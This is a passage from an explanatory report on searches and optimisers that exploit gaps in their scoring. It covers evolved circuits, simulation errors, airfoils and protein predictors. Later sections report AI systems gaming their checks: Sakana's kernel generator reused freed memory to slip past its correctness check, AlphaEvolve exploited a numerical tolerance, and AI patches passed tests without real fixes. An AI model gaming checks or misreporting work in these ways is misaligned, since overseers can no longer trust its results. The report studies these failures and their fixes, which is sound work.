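Thompson's specification did not require the circuit to work on other chips, and the circuit itself did tell the tones apart on the chip where it evolved. Whether it counts as an exploit depends on what he wanted. He was studying what evolution could do with silicon without the usual design rules, and for that purpose the circuit solved the problem. A manufacturer would have needed it to work on every chip of the same model. Thompson called this kind of over-fitting the outstanding problem with his approach.

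The score in the oscillator experiment did not require the circuit to generate its own output signal. An engineer who asks for an oscillator assumes that it will, much as Dantzig's doctor assumed that nobody would eat 200 bouillon cubes. The radios failed at the intended task even on the original board in the original room. A minimum amplitude of 100 millivolts would have ruled out the radios that Bird and Layzell describe, but not one with more amplification.

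The two omissions need different fixes. Scoring every candidate on ten motherboards in the same laboratory would have exposed circuits that relied on a particular set of transistors. A circuit that acted as a radio could still have passed, because the same PCs would have been close to all ten motherboards. Testing in a shielded box would have blocked the radio signals but would not have stopped circuits from relying on particular transistors.

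Layzell's ten real oscillators had the portability problem too. Replacing their transistors with others of the same type changed the frequency by as much as 30 percent, although the originals had come within 1 percent of the target. Some of the oscillators stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. They worked again, with the iron on or off, only after the computer reset the switches in the same order as before. Bird and Layzell suspected that the circuits needed some starting condition, such as a stored charge, which only that order produced.

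In earlier experiments, some of Layzell's circuits had used the oscilloscope attached to check them as a connection to 0 volts, and they stopped working when he unplugged it. A simulated circuit with a resistor in place of the oscilloscope worked, which confirmed the explanation.

Jason Lohn, who led a NASA group on evolvable systems, told Salon about similar results in other experiments. Researchers had accidentally powered the circuits through a faulty wire, and when they repaired it, many of the most promising circuits stopped working.

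### What analysis could explain

Lohn divided engineers into those who want a working black box and those who need to know what is inside, and said his group could not really help the second kind. By 1999 Thompson and Layzell had shown that even someone who only wants a working circuit has reasons to analyse it. Fitness tests are short, so a circuit that behaves well for a long time and then permanently changes its behaviour could pass them all. Analysis can sometimes rule this out.

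They began by treating the tone discriminator as if it were an ordinary digital circuit and drawing its logic diagram. The diagram contained loops that digital design rules forbid, so it could not fully explain the circuit. But it showed that whenever the input was high, the signals in two of the circuit's three parts had to settle into a fixed state within about 20 nanoseconds. Measurements showed that the third part was also static while the input was high. The output changed only after the input fell, and it reached the right value within 200 nanoseconds.

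The input stays high for 500 microseconds per cycle of the slower tone and 50 microseconds per cycle of the faster one. The circuit responded correctly to this difference, even for a single pulse, although it appeared inactive during the pulse.

Thompson and Layzell tested this in several ways. The chip's power consumption fell to its resting level during the pulse. They routed signals from each loop to an external pin, one at a time, and saw no activity. They also built a detector on the chip for very brief pulses, and it found none. They simulated the circuit with many delays and stray capacitances, and rebuilt it from separate chips, but neither version could tell the tones apart.

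They also went back through the evolutionary run to the first circuit that responded to frequency. After each pulse, it oscillated at one of two rates, depending on the pulse's length. Its immediate predecessor always oscillated at the lower rate, yet the two circuits had identical logic diagrams and differed only in details that should not have mattered, such as where a cell took an input it did not use.

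They could explain most of the final circuit from this evidence. The length of the pulse leaves one part of the circuit in a slightly different starting state. When the input falls, that part begins to oscillate in a way that depends on its starting state, and the other two parts turn the first 100 nanoseconds of this oscillation into a steady output. The delays between the parts are critical. The apparently unconnected cells all lie on or beside the wires that carry these signals, and changing the delays in simulation had much the same effect as interfering with those cells.

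They ruled out circulating pulses, self-heating and other possibilities, but could not explain how the chip retained the length of the pulse. Bird and Layzell later described the mechanism as a subtle analogue property, possibly parasitic capacitance (the unintended ability of wires and transistors to store a little charge).

In this report's terms, Thompson and Layzell only partly understood the circuit. They could not identify the feature that made it work, but they knew a good deal about when it would stop working. It performed worse on another chip of the same model, and changes in temperature shifted the frequencies it could separate. Their analysis gave little reason to expect sudden changes after long use. The logic returns to the same fixed state each time the input goes high, so an irregularity is very unlikely to build up over many cycles.

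The real oscillators were harder to explain. Bird and Layzell could probe the connections of the board's switches but not the circuitry inside them, which almost certainly contributed to the oscillation. A simulation that included all the stray capacitance they expected did not oscillate.

### Evolving for more than one chip

Digital design rules make a circuit portable even if no one specifies portability as a goal. Gordon and Bentley explain in *On Evolvable Hardware* that if a design gives every cell time to settle, and the chip stays within the manufacturer's limits, small differences between chips don't affect the result. When Thompson dropped the rules to give evolution more freedom, he also lost this protection, and nothing in the score rewarded portability in its place.

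In his 1996 paper, Thompson proposed adding the missing condition to the score by testing each candidate on about ten chips from separate batches, held at different temperatures and run at a range of supply voltages. The chips could run in parallel, so the extra tests would not slow the search. *Explorations in design space* (1999), which he wrote with colleagues, presents a strategy for evolving circuits that are robust to such variations.

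Gordon and Bentley report that Thompson tried it, first listing the conditions that had affected the original circuit, including temperature, power supply, differences in manufacture, nearby electronics and position on the chip. He then evolved the final population of the first experiment further on five FPGAs kept at the limits of those conditions. Some robustness emerged in four cases out of five. Even in those cases, a circuit was not guaranteed to work under every combination of conditions between the limits.

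Adding more test conditions does not always help. Gordon and Bentley contrast Thompson's result with attempts by Miller and Thomson to evolve a circuit that multiplies three-bit numbers. When the score covered only some possible inputs, the evolved circuits did not multiply correctly in general, even with a new random selection each generation. One difference is that temperature and voltage vary smoothly, so a circuit that works at both extremes has a fair chance of working in between, whereas a correct answer to one multiplication gives much less assurance about others.

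Xilinx discontinued the XC6200 series soon after Thompson's experiments, and manufacturers stopped publishing their chips' bit formats, which ended this line of work for nearly two decades. It became possible again when hobbyists decoded the format of a cheap modern chip, the Lattice iCE40. Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021), in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, used the chip to repeat Thompson's evolution of an oscillator, which he had published in 1995, before the tone discriminator.

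They first loaded a hand-designed oscillator onto four chips of the same model. Its frequency ranged from 9.365 to 9.912 MHz, a spread of about 6 percent. Their evolved oscillator varied far more. On two other chips it produced no measurable output, and on a third it ran at a completely different frequency, around 30 kHz. When they heated the original chip to 62°C, the frequency rose by several orders of magnitude before the output dropped to zero. At 7°C, the chip produced no output for several minutes, until it had warmed up. The test covered only one evolved circuit on a handful of chips, but it suggests that the dependence Thompson found was not peculiar to the XC6216.

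The evolved oscillator also exploited a gap in its scoring, which counted the pulses in one second and compared the total with a target but did not require the pulses to be evenly spaced. On an oscilloscope, the best circuit showed a constant high voltage interrupted by dips at irregular intervals, and its measured frequency differed from the target by as much as 100 Hz. Whitley and colleagues suggest that the one-second test may have been too short to enforce a steady rhythm.

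In 2021 Elektor's *Circuit Shorts* compared Thompson's circuit with the use of AI to decide where components go on a chip, and warned that a circuit nobody fully understands may be impossible to verify fully. The comparison is weaker for ordinary digital chips, because engineers can check that a strange layout obeys the usual timing rules without knowing why the AI put each block where it did. Designers of analogue circuits have no comparable formal rules, as Gordon and Bentley note, so the comparison is stronger there.

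## Designs fitted to the errors of a computer model

Simulating candidates instead of building them excludes the stray physical effects that Layzell's radios used, but it introduces its own errors. Most simulators replace something continuous with a limited number of pieces, for example by advancing time in steps, dividing a steel plate into small squares or testing a wing at a few speeds. They are accurate as long as nothing important happens between the pieces. Designs drawn by hand seldom depend on what happens there, but a search will produce designs that do if they score higher.

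### Free energy for simulated swimmers

In the early 1990s Karl Sims, then at the computer company Thinking Machines, evolved virtual creatures built from rigid blocks. *Evolved Virtual Creatures* (Sims, 1994) describes how a genetic algorithm like Thompson's bred populations of several hundred for tasks such as swimming. The simulation represented water only as a resisting force on each moving surface, which grew with the surface's area and speed.

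Some of Sims's early simulated swimmers moved at impossible speeds by rapidly twitching small body parts. According to *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, Sims first calculated their motion with Euler's method, the simplest way to advance a simulation in time. It worked well for typical movements, but its errors built up in fast movements and added energy to the creatures' motion.

A weight on a spring shows where the energy comes from. Let x be its position, v its velocity and ω its frequency in radians per second, so that its acceleration is −ω²x. Euler's method assumes that velocity and acceleration stay constant during a time step of length h:

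new x = x + hv

new v = v − hω²x

The energy is proportional to v² + ω²x². After one step it is proportional to

(v − hω²x)² + ω²(x + hv)² = (1 + ω²h²)(v² + ω²x²).

The two terms containing xv cancel, so each step multiplies the energy by 1 + ω²h², although a real spring would gain none. If ωh = 0.1, which means about 63 steps per oscillation, the energy grows by 1 percent per step and doubles in 70 steps. On a graph of v against ωx, the true motion follows a circle. Each step of Euler's method follows a tangent to the circle, so it always lands outside.

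Fast movements gain far more energy from the error than slow ones. With steps of one millisecond and no drag, a weight that oscillates once a second gains 48 percent in ten seconds, while one that oscillates five times a second ends up with about 19,000 times its original energy. Drag can hide the error from a programmer who watches only slow strokes. If drag alone would remove energy at an average rate of γ per second, each step multiplies the energy by an average of 1 − γh + ω²h², where h is the step length and ω is the angular frequency. This factor exceeds 1 only when ω is greater than √(γ/h), so slower strokes lose energy, as they should.

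These figures illustrate the mechanism but do not reconstruct what Sims saw, because a creature with jointed limbs is more complicated than a spring. The simulator he later described in print used a more accurate method, which also shortened its steps when the estimated error was too large. At ωh = 0.1, methods of that kind change a spring's energy by roughly one part in a hundred million per step.

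Errors in simulating collisions gave other creatures free energy. When Sims evolved creatures to jump, some knocked the corners of two of their own parts together, and an error in the collision code threw them into the air. Nick Cheney and colleagues found a subtler error when evolving soft robots built from small cells. To save computing time, their simulator used longer time steps for robots with fewer cells, which it treated as more stable. The robots evolved to have only a few cells, and the time steps became so long that the lowest cells could sink into the ground before the program detected a collision. The program then pushed the cells out, and the repeated pushes made the robots vibrate quickly across the floor. Cheney's team increased the damping at the ground, set a minimum robot size and changed the formula for the time step.

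In that case the design controlled the accuracy of its own test, so the search could raise the score by making the test less accurate. Robert Feldt's 1997 work had a similar weakness. He evolved software to brake a plane smoothly as it landed on an aircraft carrier, with a score that penalized high forces on the plane and pilot. Some candidates braked so violently that the force was too large a number for the computer to store. The stored value rolled over to zero, and the candidates received perfect scores.

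Correcting one error in a model can expose another. William Punch worked with physicists to find low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, and the search placed all the atoms at the same point. The physicists corrected their energy model to rule this out, but the next results broke a different physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration.

Researchers sent in these stories after a call for anecdotes on mailing lists. The organizers chose from more than 90 submissions, and most such results had never been published. The collection therefore shows that very different simulators have this weakness, but not how often it spoils an experiment. Some researchers now add noise to their simulators so that designs cannot rely on small errors.

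### Checkerboards that only look stiff

Structural engineers use topology optimization to decide where material should go. A typical task is to design the stiffest bracket from a fixed amount of metal. The program divides the available space into small elements, selects which to fill, and calculates how far the structure bends under load. Early results often contained patches where filled and empty elements alternated like a checkerboard. Sigmund and Petersson's 1998 survey, *Numerical instabilities in topology optimization*, lists these patches among the method's three main numerical problems. The other two are designs that change qualitatively when the elements get smaller, and searches that produce different designs when the user changes a setting.

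The simplest square element has a node at each corner and assumes that displacement varies linearly along each edge. Elements pass forces to each other only through the nodes. In a checkerboard, every node touches two filled squares, diagonally opposite each other, and two empty ones. If the whole patch stretches evenly, the two filled squares are under the same stress and pull on the node with equal force in opposite directions, so the forces cancel. The same is true at every node, so according to the calculation the patch stays evenly stretched, and each filled square resists as strongly as it would in a solid plate.

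Half the squares are filled, so the patch appears to have half the stiffness of solid metal, the most that any arrangement using half the metal can achieve. Real squares that met only at their corners would pivot there or snap apart, and could carry almost no load. A corresponding error occurs for heat flow. The exact conductivity of a two-material checkerboard is the geometric mean of the two materials' conductivities. If the "empty" squares conduct one ten-thousandth as well as the filled ones, the true patch conducts 1 percent as well as solid material, but the corner-node calculation gives 50 percent.

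A common method of topology optimization gives the checkerboard an even greater advantage. Search is easier if each element can have any density ρ between 0 and 1, but a manufacturer can't make half-dense steel. Programs therefore discourage intermediate densities by giving an element only ρ³ times the stiffness of solid material. An evenly half-dense patch then has an eighth of the stiffness of solid metal, while a checkerboard of the same weight appears to have half, which is four times as much.

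The program has no coding error in the usual sense. Its elements work well for ordinary plates and beams, where the stress changes little from one element to the next. Anyone who suspects a checkerboard can test for it by keeping the pattern and dividing each square into many smaller elements. The calculated stiffness then falls, because material near the corners can deform in ways the larger elements did not allow.

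Engineers can counter checkerboard patterns by using elements with additional nodes between the corners, limiting the total length of the boundary between metal and empty space, or applying a filter borrowed from image processing. One type of filter replaces each element's density with a weighted average of the densities around it. Suppose the weights fall linearly to zero at a distance of 1.5 element widths. The filled squares of a checkerboard then have a density of 48 percent and the empty ones 52 percent. The cubic rule reduces the apparent stiffness of the patch to about an eighth of that of solid metal, so alternating the squares no longer helps.

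The filter is a broader repair than Dantzig's cap on bouillon, which did not limit other salty foods. It suppresses any pattern too fine for the elements to represent properly, including patterns nobody has seen yet. It also sets a minimum feature size that does not depend on the element size, so using smaller elements does not keep adding thinner struts. But it also blurs edges and excludes some thin struts that would have worked.

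### Airfoils with a bump for each test

Mark Drela, an aerodynamicist at MIT, found a similar problem in wing design, although the gaps were between test conditions instead of mesh nodes. In *Pros and Cons of Airfoil Optimization* (1998), he tried to improve the DAE-11, a wing cross-section he had designed by traditional methods in 1987 for the human-powered aircraft Daedalus. A person produces little power, so the wing needed as little drag as possible.

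Engineers describe the forces on an airfoil with a lift coefficient and a drag coefficient, which adjust for the size of the wing and the speed and density of the air. The lift coefficient varies as the aircraft changes speed or turns, and Drela expected Daedalus to fly at values between 1.0 and 1.5. In the first experiment he minimized drag only at 1.25.

He described changes to the surface as a sum of sine waves and let the optimizer choose their sizes. Shorter waves allowed finer detail. With 40 waves and only the lift fixed, the search soon produced an airfoil too thin to build. After several attempts he found workable constraints, which fixed the thickness at two places, the angles of the front and back edges, and the wing's tendency to twist nose-down. Without the last constraint, the optimizer increased this tendency, which would have required a heavier wing.

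With 40 free parameters left after these constraints, the drag coefficient fell 16 percent, from 0.00994 to 0.00836. (Drela's text misplaces the decimal point and gives the reduction as 13 percent, but his graph shows the correct scale.) Drela then calculated the drag at other lift coefficients, which the search had not used. As he added parameters, the drag reduction covered a narrower range of lift coefficients, and eventually almost none. The new airfoil was worse than the DAE-11 for practical purposes.

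The cause was a small bump on the wing's surface. At the low speeds of human-powered flight, the smooth layer of air next to the wing tends to separate from the surface, become turbulent and reattach farther back, enclosing a bubble of slow air. The mixing where the flow reattaches causes drag. The optimizer had added the bump to fill this bubble, but the bubble moves when the lift changes. At lower lift, the air separated from the bump itself and formed a larger bubble. At higher lift, the air became turbulent too far forward, which increased friction and soon led to a stall.

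Drela responded by scoring the airfoil at more values of lift, with greater weight on the higher ones.

| Lift coefficients in the score | Parameters needed to approach the optimum | Resulting airfoil |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 40 | One bump, with a benefit only very close to 1.25 |
| 1.0 and 1.5 | 60 | Two bumps, and still worse than the DAE-11 in practice |
| 0.8, 1.0, 1.2, 1.4, 1.5 and 1.6 | 90 | Six bumps, with drag rising slightly between the tested values |

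Each of the airfoil's six bumps rose just far enough to meet the separated air at one of the tested conditions. Drela called the design a "rather silly" optimum that even the most experienced aerodynamicist could not have foreseen. The rest of the surface was slightly rough because very small irregularities made almost no difference to the calculated drag, so the optimizer did not remove them.

Drela said the optimizer had given a demonstrably correct answer to the problem as posed, and he did not blame the flow calculation either. The results came from a computer, so they do not show how a real six-bump wing would fly. But even if the flow program was right about every tested condition, the score was a poor model of how Daedalus would use its wing, because it treated performance at six values of lift as representative of the whole range.

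He also proposed that the number of test conditions needed for a smooth airfoil should grow in proportion to the number of design parameters. More parameters let the optimizer shape smaller features, so the test conditions must be closer together to penalize them. With enough conditions, neighbouring bumps would merge into a smooth surface. But each condition adds computation, so searches with many parameters become very slow. A designer can instead restrict the curvature or use fewer parameters, much as a filter restricts topology optimization, but may then miss a better shape.

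Drela's second example was the RAE-2822, a standard test airfoil for aircraft that fly near the speed of sound. At those speeds a shock wave can form over the wing and cause drag. In his first attempt, he fixed the thickness at one point and reduced drag by 40 percent. But the new shape was unsuitable for an airliner because it was thinner everywhere else along the box that carries the wing's load. He replaced the thickness constraint with one on how much the box would stretch when the wing bent. The drag coefficient at Mach 0.74 then fell 37 percent, from 0.0178 to 0.0112, and the shock disappeared.

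Drela called this improvement partly illusory too. A slight bump near the middle of the upper surface had removed the shock at Mach 0.74, but drag rose considerably at lower speeds, and a strong shock returned above Mach 0.74. The optimizer had also hollowed out the underside in front of the box, which might have been impractical to build. Scoring the airfoil at four speeds between Mach 0.68 and 0.76 gave a much better result. The new airfoil still had small bumps where the shocks formed at the tested speeds, a thin back edge and the hollow underneath, but Drela considered it an attractive improvement on the original.

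In Drela's view, designers who use an optimizer still work by trial and error, but they keep adjusting the statement of the problem rather than adjusting the shape by hand. They cannot know the right objective and constraints at the outset unless they have long experience with very similar problems. From each faulty airfoil, Drela learned of a requirement he had not written down, such as thickness along the whole box. The method also pointed to possible improvements after a designer's intuition had run out.

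Besides checking the score, Drela compared the shapes, calculated drag at untested conditions and examined how fast the air moved above each bump. This let him explain why the bumps reduced drag and when they would increase it. From the drag curve alone, he could have rejected the first airfoil, but he would not have known that a second test condition would produce a second bump.

### Predictors trained on measurements

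Chemists and biologists often replace a physical simulation with a much faster neural network trained on laboratory measurements. The network has no time steps or mesh, but its training examples play a role like that of Drela's test conditions, because they are where the model has had to match reality. *A data-driven generative strategy to avoid reward hacking in multi-objective molecular design* attributes misleading predictions in this field to candidates far from the training data. A search that keeps raising the predicted score can reach such candidates because nothing in its objective keeps it near that data.

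Fahlberg, Freschlin and colleagues (2023), in *Neural network extrapolation to distant regions of the protein fitness landscape*, trained several types of neural network on the same measurements of how variants of a small protein, GB1, bind to an antibody. They used each network to design new variants and tested thousands of them in the laboratory. The designs differed markedly between networks even though the training data were identical, so some of the differences must have come from the type of network and not from the protein. Simpler networks worked best for designs fairly close to the training data. More complex convolutional networks could design proteins much farther from the training data that still folded but no longer worked.

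Some artefacts are easy to recognize. *RosettaSearch* (2026) used language models to propose protein sequences and scored them partly by pLDDT, a structure-prediction program's estimate of its own accuracy. The language models raised the score by repeating short motifs, adding long runs of the amino acid alanine, and making sequences trivially short or excessively long. Drug designers see a similar problem with docking scores, which estimate how well a molecule fits a protein. *In Search of Beautiful Molecules* describes how a program may attach long, flexible chains to a molecule because every additional contact with the protein improves the score, even after the chains have stopped being useful. The chains make the molecule harder to synthesize and less able to enter cells.

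Other artefacts look like reasonable designs. Chemists now dock libraries of billions of molecules, and as the libraries grow, the rare molecules that the scoring method wrongly rates highly can take up more of the top ranks. *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* includes 1,293 high-ranking molecules that researchers tested against AmpC, a bacterial enzyme, and only 247 inhibited it. Newer learned models were no better at telling inhibitors from inactive molecules. The docking score ranked an inhibitor above an inactive molecule 76.5 percent of the time, compared with 68.1 percent for Boltz-2 and 60.5 percent for AlphaFold 3's confidence score.

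Scoring a design with a second predictor can show how much of its improvement is specific to the predictor it was designed against. *AutoNovo* (Shor and Venugopalan, 2026) used an AI system to write programs that redesign DNA to be more accessible to the proteins that control genes, as judged by one of three predictors. The three predictors broadly agreed on 100 starting sequences, with correlations of about 0.73 to 0.81. The table gives average scores for sequences designed against the predictor BPNet, with the signs reversed so that higher is better. Each column has its own scale.

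| Design program | BPNet | ChromBPNet | Enformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdaBeam (written by people) | 21.9 | 10.1 | 804 |
| Ledidi (written by people) | 40.9 | 10.0 | 1,055 |
| Best AI-written program on BPNet | 61.2 | 9.1 | 1,098 |

From the first row to the last, the BPNet score nearly triples while the ChromBPNet score falls by about a tenth. The Enformer score rises by 37 percent, so the gain does not all come from BPNet's peculiarities. However, the AI system had used both BPNet and Enformer, but not ChromBPNet, to choose among versions of that program. Shor and Venugopalan did not make the DNA, so none of these scores shows how it would behave in a cell.

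Predictors of how immune receptors bind to their targets have the same weakness. *Iterative attack-and-defend framework for improving TCR-epitope binding prediction models* trained a program to generate receptor sequences that would score highly on each of five predictors. All five gave high scores to implausible sequences. For most of the predictors, the number of false positives grew as training continued, although these were identified by other software rather than by a laboratory test.

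A direct laboratory test comes from Li, Vlachos and Bryant (2025), in *Design of linear and cyclic peptide binders from protein sequence information*. They designed peptides, which are short chains of amino acids, to bind to an enzyme called ribonuclease. Each search started from a random sequence and made 1,000 rounds of mutations, keeping those that improved the score from a modified version of AlphaFold2. The quantity to minimize was

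average distance from the peptide's atoms to the target ÷ AlphaFold2's confidence in the peptide.

A peptide could therefore score well when AlphaFold2 confidently placed it against the enzyme, even if it would not bind in reality. Li and colleagues then scored the resulting peptides with AlphaFold-Multimer, a related but separately trained program. For each length from 8 to 20 amino acids, they made one peptide that both programs favoured and one that AlphaFold2 favoured but AlphaFold-Multimer scored badly.

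Five of the 13 peptides with good scores from both programs bound to the enzyme at least moderately well, compared with two of the 13 with a good score from only one. The best peptide bound about 160 times as strongly as a known binder. All 26 had scored well on the model that guided the search, but 19 did not bind even moderately well.

The comparison between the two groups is weak evidence that agreement between the programs matters. If it made no difference, chance would put at least five of the seven successful peptides in the first group about 19 percent of the time. The second program also made mistakes in both directions. At a length of 14, the peptide that both programs scored well did not detectably bind, while the one with a bad AlphaFold-Multimer score bound well. The experiment also used only one target protein, which was attached to another protein that might have affected the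 measurements.

A design can fail even if the search did not fit it to an error in the model. Ordinary prediction errors, like those behind the optimizer's curse, would also produce failures, as would an accurate prediction of the wrong property. *Design Trade-Offs between Target Binding and Self-Association* examined proteins that were designed to bind to the virus that causes COVID-19 but failed. AlphaFold2's confidence in how they would fold averaged 90 to 93 out of 100, about the same as for binders known to work. The folding predictions may well have been right, since a protein can fold correctly without binding to its target.

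Failures are common across the field. *A simple probabilistic AlphaFold interaction score* uses a collection of 3,766 binders designed for 15 target proteins. Of these binders, 436, or 11.6 percent, bound in laboratory tests. The tests used different thresholds for success, so the percentage is only a rough guide. In *Evaluating zero‐shot prediction of monomeric protein design success*, Garcia, Dixit and Rocklin (2026) assembled 614 designed proteins with known laboratory results and found that AlphaFold, ESMFold and ProteinMPNN separated the successes from the failures only moderately well.

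Drela traced his airfoil's narrow benefit to a bump and explained what the air did there. Li and colleagues looked for a comparable sign in their peptides by comparing length, electric charge, water-repelling content and both programs' scores. Among the peptides with measurable binding, AlphaFold-Multimer's score correlated closely with binding strength, but no measure separated all the peptides that bound from those that did not.

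## Programs and constructions that satisfy their scoring code

Drela wanted an airfoil that worked across a range of lift coefficients, but his score sampled only a few, and the optimizer shaped one bump for each. Scoring code for software and mathematics has similar gaps. People who pose these problems usually want a property to hold in every case, such as a program handling any input, or to hold exactly, such as two distances being equal. But a computer can test only finitely many cases, and its ordinary arithmetic rounds most results. The code therefore checks a sample of cases and accepts nearly equal numbers, so a candidate can pass even if it fails between the samples or is only nearly right.

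For example, suppose a function must never be negative between 0 and 1, but the code checks it only at 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1. The function cos(200πx) equals 1 at all 101 points, so it passes, yet it is negative on half of the interval. Nobody would propose this function by accident, but a search for functions with a low average could well find it, because its average is zero.

### Patches that deleted the faulty feature

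GenProg, an automatic program repair system from the universities of Virginia and New Mexico, is an early large-scale example. It starts with a faulty program and a set of tests, at least one of which the program fails. It makes many altered copies, for instance by deleting a statement or inserting one from elsewhere in the program. It runs the tests on each copy and breeds new candidates from those that pass the most, much as Thompson bred circuits. In practice, the search stops when a candidate passes the tests, although according to the project's own page, squaresLab's *Evolutionary Program Repair*, it stops when a candidate fixes the bug and retains all required functionality.

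*A Systematic Study of Automated Program Repair* (Le Goues, Dewey-Vogt and colleagues, 2012) reported that GenProg had fixed 55 of 105 bugs for $8 each. For *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (2015), Qi, Long and colleagues reran the tests on patches from GenProg and two related systems, AE and RSRepair, and read the patches that passed. RSRepair searches at random.

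| | GenProg | RSRepair | AE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defects reported as fixed | 55 of 105 | 24 of 24 | 54 of 105 |
| Patches examined | 414 | 120 | 54 |
| Patches that gave correct output on every test | 110 | 44 | 27 |
| Of these, patches equivalent to one deletion | 104 | 37 | 22 |
| Correct patches | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Defects with a correct patch | 2 | 2 | 3 |

Most of GenProg's patches had not really passed the tests. The test script for the programming language PHP was itself written in PHP, and GenProg ran it on the patched version, so a patch that broke PHP could also break the script that was supposed to report the failure. GenProg checked only part of the script's exit code, a number that a program returns when it ends, and a crash could leave that part at zero, which meant success. GenProg wrongly accepted 167 of 196 PHP patches this way. For the image library libtiff, 73 of the 78 test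 scripts checked only that the program returned an exit code of zero, not the image it produced. That let through another 137 bad patches. These 304 patches were all the GenProg patches that failed the real tests.

The 110 patches that passed exposed a gap in the tests. All but six had the same effect as deleting a single statement or block, or making a function return early or the program exit early. Typically, the only test that used a feature was the one that triggered its bug, so removing the feature removed the failure. One such patch left a compression program unable to decompress ordinary files. Others removed a faulty safety check from libtiff, which reopened a vulnerability that let remote attackers run code.

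Deleting code is sometimes the right repair. Qi and colleagues built a system called Kali that did little except delete code, and it correctly fixed three defects, including the two that GenProg had correctly fixed. It found patches that passed the tests for 27 defects, compared with GenProg's 18. The researchers found that Kali's wrong patches often pointed to the exact lines a developer needed to change, though they did not recommend it as a repair tool.

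They then corrected the test scripts, added tests that exposed the wrong patches, and ran GenProg again on the cases where it had gone wrong. It produced 13 new patches for two defects, all of them wrong. After they added a test for each of those defects, it produced no patches. One likely reason is that GenProg could rarely construct a correct patch from the changes available to it, so even fairly good tests would accept mostly wrong ones. A later system could construct correct patches for 20 of the 105 defects, but GenProg could have constructed only three of those patches.

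The score also gave the search little guidance. Most of the faulty programs failed only one test, so a partial repair could not score higher than the original program. RSRepair's random search reportedly found patches faster than GenProg did.

Reading the patches did not always reveal that they were wrong either. In an earlier study that Qi and colleagues discuss, developers answered maintenance questions about code with GenProg's patches as accurately as about code with human-written patches, and with less effort. A patch that removes a feature leaves less code to maintain. There is no sign that any of the developers noticed the errors.

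### AI-written patches

Language models write far better patches than GenProg did and can read the bug report as well as the code, but passing the tests still does not guarantee a correct repair. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025), Wang, Pradel and Liu studied patches from three AI systems on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports and feature requests from Python projects. The benchmark counted 7.8 percent of the patches as correct although they failed the developers' full set of tests. The researchers also generated new tests to compare the passing patches with the human repairs, and found that 29.6 percent of the passing patches behaved differently. A difference is not always a mistake, but they judged 28.6 percent of the differing patches to be certainly wrong.

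Project maintainers expect more from code than passing tests. In 2025, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 tasks from open-source projects. The model passed the maintainers' tests 38 percent of the time, but none of its work was ready to merge (add to the project) as it stood. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR asked maintainers to review patches from older AI systems, dating from 2024 and 2025. They would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the benchmark's tests, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in their decisions. Some of the rejections were for poor code quality, so the rejection rate does not measure how many patches failed to fix the bug.

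### A GPU program that avoided its correctness check

Some searches score a program on speed as well as correctness. In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced a system that used language models to write kernels, small programs that run on graphics processors (GPUs). *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) describes the system, which translated operations from PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library, into CUDA, the software platform for Nvidia's GPUs. It checked whether each kernel's output matched PyTorch's within a tolerance, then evolved faster versions of the kernels that matched.

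The system matched or beat PyTorch's speed on 186 of 250 benchmark tasks. The median speedup was 1.52 times on those tasks and 1.34 times on all 250. A few operations had speedups of 50 times or more. The company had promised gains of 10 to 100 times in its publicity.

Outsiders who tested the kernels could not reproduce the claimed speedups. Sakana then acknowledged that its system had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code" and had used it in a number of cases to avoid the correctness check, according to *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025). Clark (2025), in *Import AI 401*, wrote that the system had "essentially marked its own homework". In a statement reproduced on the wiki page *AI CUDA Engineer* (2025), the company credited X user @main_horse with helping to identify the problem.

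Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* lists a closely related exploit among those the lab has seen. The evaluation code runs PyTorch to compute the right answer, then releases the memory that held it. A kernel that allocates the same amount of memory may receive the same block, with the right answer still in it. If the kernel then does nothing, the evaluation code reads the old answer and accepts it as the kernel's output.

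A kernel that does no work is faster than any kernel that does some, so a search for speed will select it if it passes the correctness check. The largest speedups are therefore the most suspect. A few false entries would hardly change a median over 186 tasks, but they could easily account for a 50x speedup.

Sakana's page for the project now presents *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, which acknowledges loopholes in existing benchmarks. The paper's robust-kbench tests kernels more rigorously by varying the conditions, and the revised KernelBench does so by adding guidance on whether a claimed speedup is plausible.

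### AlphaEvolve and the crowded polygon

Even when a mathematician can state a problem's condition precisely, the scoring code may only approximate it. *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) describes tests of Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. AlphaEvolve uses a language model to rewrite programs and keeps the ones that score best on code supplied by the user. Usually each program is a search routine with a fixed time limit, and its score is that of the best object it finds. A single call to the language model can therefore start a search through millions of candidates.

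Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that AlphaEvolve improved on the best known result for 23 of the problems, matched it for 36 and fell short on the other eight. The paper also describes a "cheating phenomenon", in which the system exploited flaws in the scoring code.

In one of the problems, the mathematician Paul Erdős asked whether every convex polygon has a vertex with no four other vertices at the same distance from it. A counterexample would be a convex polygon in which every vertex has four others at exactly equal distances. In a blog post of 5 November 2025, Terence Tao, one of the paper's authors, wrote that their first version of the code accepted distances as equal if they agreed to high numerical precision. AlphaEvolve promptly put many of the vertices in almost the same place, so the differences between their distances were too small for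 the code to detect.

An octagon shows why this works. Its vertices lie on a circle of diameter 1, four close together at one end of a diameter and four at the other, with neighbours in each group a small distance h apart. The octagon is convex because all its vertices lie on a circle. If a point is a distance s around the circle from the point opposite a vertex, its straight-line distance from that vertex is cos(s), or about 1 − s²/2 for small s. For any vertex, s is at most 3h for all four points in the opposite group, so their distances from the vertex differ by at most about 4.5h².

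If h is 10⁻⁷, the four distances differ by less than 5 × 10⁻¹⁴. A check with a tolerance of 10⁻¹² would accept all eight vertices, although the octagon is irrelevant to Erdős's question. Tightening the tolerance would only make the search move the points closer together.

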